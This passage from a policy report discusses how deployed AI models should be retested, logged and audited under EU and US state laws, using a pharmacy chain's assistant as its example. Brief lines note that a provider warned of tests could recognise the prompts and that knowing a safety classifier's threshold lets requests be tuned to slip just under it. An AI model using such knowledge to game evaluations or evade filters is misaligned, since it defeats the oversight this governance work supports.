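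Event-based renewal requires new tests when something changes, while calendar-based renewal requires them on a fixed date. Event-based tests are timely only if someone reports or detects the change, so the pharmacy would miss a silent update by its model provider or a gradual shift in what customers ask. A yearly test might reveal either, as the repeated bias audit described earlier revealed a change in a model whose name had stayed the same. If changes happen at random times, though, the test would come six months after a change on average. The pharmacy would also have to repeat the whole test even if the system had not changed.

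Event-based rules can also miss small changes that add up. If a rule requires new tests only when an update changes more than 2% of decisions, a series of smaller updates can together exceed that limit without triggering any tests. As with leakage, the remedy is to compare each new version directly with the certified one.

Testing everything after every change would take a lot of pharmacists' time. If they need two minutes to mark each answer, the packet's 400 questions take more than 13 hours, and weekly changes would bring the total to nearly 700 hours a year. According to CERRE, the Blue Guide does not require repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. But those aspects are hard to identify, because fine-tunes often change answers on unrelated subjects.

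Marking only the answers on which the two versions disagree, as in DISCERN, would take much less time. At the 4.24% rate in the earlier example, each change would require marking about 17 answers, which would take 34 minutes, or roughly 30 hours a year for weekly changes. High-risk subjects would still need their separate tests.

Strict rules can also delay a safety fix. Suppose the assistant recommends adult doses for children in 0.1% of its 50,000 monthly conversations. If the fix has to wait six weeks for certification, about 70 more parents will get dangerous advice. A rule requiring a complete new packet before any prompt change would also have prevented OpenAI's stopgap prompt for GPT-4o in April 2025. But a hurried fix can also do harm, for example if it makes the assistant refuse to tell a parent what to do about an overdose.

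Some rules already require reviews both after changes and on a fixed schedule. Under Regulation 156, manufacturers assess every update, and the certificate for their update system lasts at most three years. Colorado's original law called for an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The pharmacy could sensibly log every change immediately, compare each new version with the certified one, and repeat the full packet every year and whenever the comparison shows a large difference.

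Urgent fixes need an exception with a deadline. The chain could release a fix after testing the fault itself and the high-risk subjects, then complete the remaining tests within two weeks. Until then, the packet should describe the new version as provisionally certified. If the fix failed the later tests, the chain would have to switch off the affected feature, since restoring the previous version would bring back the wrong doses.

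## Deciding who keeps, sees and checks the records

If the pharmacy chain releases an urgent fix and promises to finish testing within two weeks, outsiders need its records to check whether it finished on time. The chain may have deleted those records by then, or never written them. Several governments now regulate records of this kind, but mostly for purposes other than checking restored models, so the rules leave some gaps.

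### Logs and documentation in the EU

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system reaches the market and keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, which include software versions, changes over the system's life, changes planned in advance, and signed and dated test reports. A provider who documents all this carefully will have much of a certification packet. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

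Article 12 also requires automatic logs of events that help to identify risks or a substantial modification. For most systems, it doesn't specify what the logs must record, so a log that leaves out the safety classifier's threshold may well comply. Providers and the businesses that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

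The six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before anyone notices a fault. Suppose the chain restores its assistant in January, and in October a doctor notices that it no longer gives the kidney warning. The technical documentation still exists, but the chain may have lawfully deleted January's logs in July.

These duties start to apply with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. A provider that breaks them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum fine for giving authorities false information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%, though a provider that forged a record would probably have broken another duty as well.

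### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2, 2025, but have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before that date. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025, sets out these duties in a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the Code promise to keep the form current and to store earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. They also promise to answer requests for further information from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days.

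The form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. The suggested entry is a secure hash for a downloadable model and the service's web address for a hosted one. The address is much weaker evidence because it stays the same when the provider replaces the files behind it. The provider could supply a hash for a hosted model too.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access through the API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers.

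The Commission could use these powers to settle a dispute about a restored model. It could ask for the configuration log from before and after the restoration and have experts test both versions, if both could still be run. But most of the documentation goes to authorities and business customers, so ordinary users would depend on the Commission to request the records.

### State laws on frontier developers

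The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) relies mainly on publication. Large developers have to publish the safety frameworks and transparency reports described earlier, but nobody outside the company has to check them. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

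New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on publication, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because under all of them developers mostly assess and disclose their own risks.

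Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From that day, large developers need a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, but it mostly identifies the company, its offices and its owners. The more important duties start on January 1, 2028, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and, every year, to hire an independent auditor. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

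The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls and list the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

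Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. But it does not clearly entitle the state to them, and a developer could reasonably refuse to provide one without a court order.

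The audit covers compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, so the auditor doesn't have to compare the served model with the tested one. An auditor could still address that comparison indirectly, because the same part of the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that a restored model had kept all its safeguards against biological weapons, the auditor could reasonably ask for the log entries that support the claim.

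Under the Illinois law, a developer that skips the audit, publishes a false statement or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules. The law's list of fineable violations also omits the duty to keep the unredacted audit report, so a developer with something to hide might be better off losing the report than producing it.

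Employees may be the only people who know that a log entry is missing. The Illinois law protects employees who report violations, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer whose manager told him to leave a prompt change out of the log might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law may still protect him.

### Who may work as an auditor

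According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California has to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of an AI system's compliance with state law. Applicants describe their services, standards and certifications, but they don't have to pass an examination. The state has to announce prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

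A registered auditor may not have an interest that would impair its independence, and may not evaluate systems that it helped to build. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has some reason to be lenient.

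The most useful rule for restored models requires the auditor's report to describe anything within its scope that nobody assessed, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a company showed its auditor the weights but withheld the routing rules, readers of the report would at least learn that something was missing. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

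SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization", for bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write the criteria for this designation by January 1, 2028. It must also write procedures for suspending these organizations, for example after misrepresentations, poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Companies can choose whether to use it, and those that do get a limited benefit in court, where an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

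Illinois will require audits but will not register auditors. California will register auditors, but frontier developers will not have to hire them. MLex (2026) expects the California laws to be a first step towards audit requirements.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
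| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; disclosure statements in Illinois |
| August 2, 2027 | EU documentation for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | EU logs and documentation for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois frameworks and audits; California's criteria for verification organizations |
| August 2, 2028 | EU logs and documentation for high-risk products such as medical devices |
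| January 1, 2029 | California's ban on unregistered auditors |

None of these laws explains in detail how to check a configuration log, so auditors will have to rely on professional standards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body, suggest a good way to find missing entries. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model the company developed or modified during the period, then compares it with the training job logs and the deployment software. If the pharmacy chain lists eleven fine-tunes but its computers ran twelve training jobs, the auditor can ask about the unlisted job. The method works less well for a prompt that an engineer edited directly on a server, because no training job took place.

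### Retention periods and archived models

| Record | Minimum period | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | 10 years after it goes on the market | EU AI Act |
| Automatic logs | 6 months | EU AI Act |
| Earlier versions of the Model Documentation Form | 10 years after the model's release | Code of Practice |
| Full text behind a redaction | 5 years | SB 53; Illinois |
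| Unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is in service, plus 5 years | Illinois |
| Audit report and the evidence for it | 10 years | California's AB 1405 |

Most of these periods start from a release, a redaction or an audit, and can run out while the weights are still in an archive. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026, retires it in 2029 and restores it in 2037. The Code of Practice would have let it delete its old documentation forms in 2036. If it did, it would have the weights but no record of how the model behaved when people last used it.

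The Illinois retention period lasts as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", where "a frontier model" could mean the audited model or any of the company's frontier models. If it means the audited model, a report on a model retired in 2029 could be discarded in 2034.

A better rule would require a company that keeps a model's weights to keep the model's configuration log and packet too. Anthropic has already pledged to keep the weights of its released models, and these documents would take up very little space in comparison.

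### Voluntary promises in September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on September 12, 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

An embedded evaluator might notice an unlogged change in the week it happens, while a yearly auditor would see only what remains months later. But an evaluator who shares an office with the engineers may become reluctant to criticise them, and the company can later withdraw its invitation. The pledges will be easier to judge once the companies publish who the evaluators are, which records they can open, and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission.

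On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reports in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). It is still unclear how much power the force will have over the companies' auditors.

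The accord probably won't replace the Illinois audits, because companies can break it without penalty. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders can test a model through its API without an auditor's access, but their contracts may forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied restrict benchmarking or competing use in their terms of service. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that they could stretch to cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also bans benchmarking.

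The count of six depends on a cautious reading of those five broader clauses. A university that measures refusal rates isn't obviously building a competing product, and a court might well agree. But a researcher may not want to risk a lawsuit, and the company can close the account without suing.

Abraham and Bucknall add that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. The case shows that companies enforce these clauses, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to independent researchers because OpenAI is a direct competitor.

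Their remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) had already proposed protecting good-faith testers.

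Two of the suggested conditions have drawbacks. Giving the provider notice before a test would make it easier for a dishonest provider to recognise the prompts. Giving notice after the test but before publication would avoid this and still leave the provider time to correct mistakes. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude the pharmacy chain, which has more reason than most to check whether its supplier has changed the model. It would be more useful to protect any customer that tests a service for its own safety, and separately exclude people who use the answers to train a rival model.

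Providers have legitimate reasons for some limits on testing. Heavy automated testing costs them money, and prompts that get past a safeguard can help criminals if researchers publish them too early. A safe harbour could allow reasonable limits on the number of requests and require testers to report dangerous findings privately before publishing them.

### Secrets, safeguards and private conversations

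Companies often object that full records would expose trade secrets. The objection is sound for weights and system prompts, but not for their hashes or the date of a change. Exact details of safeguards are more sensitive, since someone who knows a classifier's threshold can adjust a request until it scores just below it.

Conversation logs raise privacy problems. A customer who asks the pharmacy about antidepressants doesn't want an auditor to read her name next to the question. Data protection law may also require the pharmacy to delete her messages, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The pharmacy can avoid this by storing the text and a random number separately and putting only a hash of the two in the log. When it deletes the text and the number, the log remains intact, and guessing the question from the hash becomes impractical. The pharmacy can keep the configuration log for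 much longer, because settings and version numbers contain nothing about customers.

Different readers can then see different parts of the records. The division below would suit a company that sells access to a model.

| Record | Public | Business customers | Auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Snapshot name and hash | The same | The files, on the company's premises |
| System prompt | Hash, and the date of each change | Changes that could affect their service | Full text |
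| Safety classifier | Date of each change | Harmless requests that it may now block | Version, threshold and test results |
| Test results | Totals and known gaps | Results relevant to their use | Every question and answer |
| Conversations | Nothing | Their own customers' only | A sample with names removed |

The details in the last column could go into sealed records. Suppose a company lowers a classifier's threshold on October 3. It writes a full log entry, encrypts it and deposits it with an archive it doesn't control. The same day, it publishes the date, the name of the changed part and a hash of the entry. If customers later complain about refused questions, a regulator can open the entry and check it against the hash. This lets the company keep its threshold secret from the public while preventing it from rewriting the entry to suit the complaint.

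The outside archive is necessary because nobody can recover a record from its hash once the company has deleted it. The regulator also needs a way to decrypt the entry, such as a copy of the key held by a court, in case the company refuses to help or goes bankrupt. The rules should also count a missing record against the company. If the company can't produce the entry for a restoration, the simplest response is to treat the certification packet as lapsed.

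The Illinois and California rules can conflict. Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from copying or removing materials, while California requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for ten years. To satisfy both with one audit, an auditor could leave a sealed copy on the developer's premises and take away the hash. California's law doesn't mention this arrangement, so the state would have to confirm that it counts as keeping the evidence.

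### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

All three audit laws let the audited company pay the auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, and AB 1405 allows reasonable compensation. These rules prevent the crudest influence, but a developer can still hire someone more agreeable next year, and the auditor knows this when writing the report. The developer also redacts the report, within legal limits, before the public sees it.

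A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it has a way to collect these fees. A smaller change would be to appoint auditors for fixed terms of several years, so that a company couldn't dismiss one after a single bad report.

Strict independence rules make it harder to find qualified auditors, because few people outside the large laboratories know how to audit a frontier model, and many of those who do used to work at one of those laboratories. A ban on all former employees could leave inexperienced auditors checking difficult systems. California's 12-month rule, which covers only people who were responsible for the subject of the audit, seems a sensible compromise.

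### Deployers who don't control the model

Suppose the pharmacy chain rents its model through an API instead of running its own copy. If the provider changes a classifier and the assistant stops answering questions about overdoses, customers will blame the chain. A regulator may also hold the chain responsible, although it couldn't have prevented the change. The state laws on frontier models don't help much, because they address catastrophic risks rather than smaller ones such as a missing warning about ibuprofen.

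The EU's AI Act gives the chain more support. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. For the chain, a useful agreement would contain at least these terms:

- The API serves a named snapshot, and the provider publishes its hash.
- The provider gives 30 days' notice of planned changes to the weights, system prompt or classifiers, and keeps the old version available during that time.
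- For urgent safety fixes, notice can follow within 24 hours of the change.
- The chain may test the service and show the results to its regulator.

A small customer can rarely negotiate such terms with a large AI company. Sending the same notice to every customer takes the provider little work, so regulators could require it without the need for separate contracts. The 24-hour exception is necessary because attackers could learn from advance notice of a new safeguard how long they have left to use the old weakness.

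Each party could then be responsible for what it controls. The chain would answer for its prompt, its tests and its response to each notice, while the provider would answer for changes it didn't announce. If no provider accepts those terms, the chain can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. That would prevent unannounced updates by a supplier, but the chain would have to keep every record itself.
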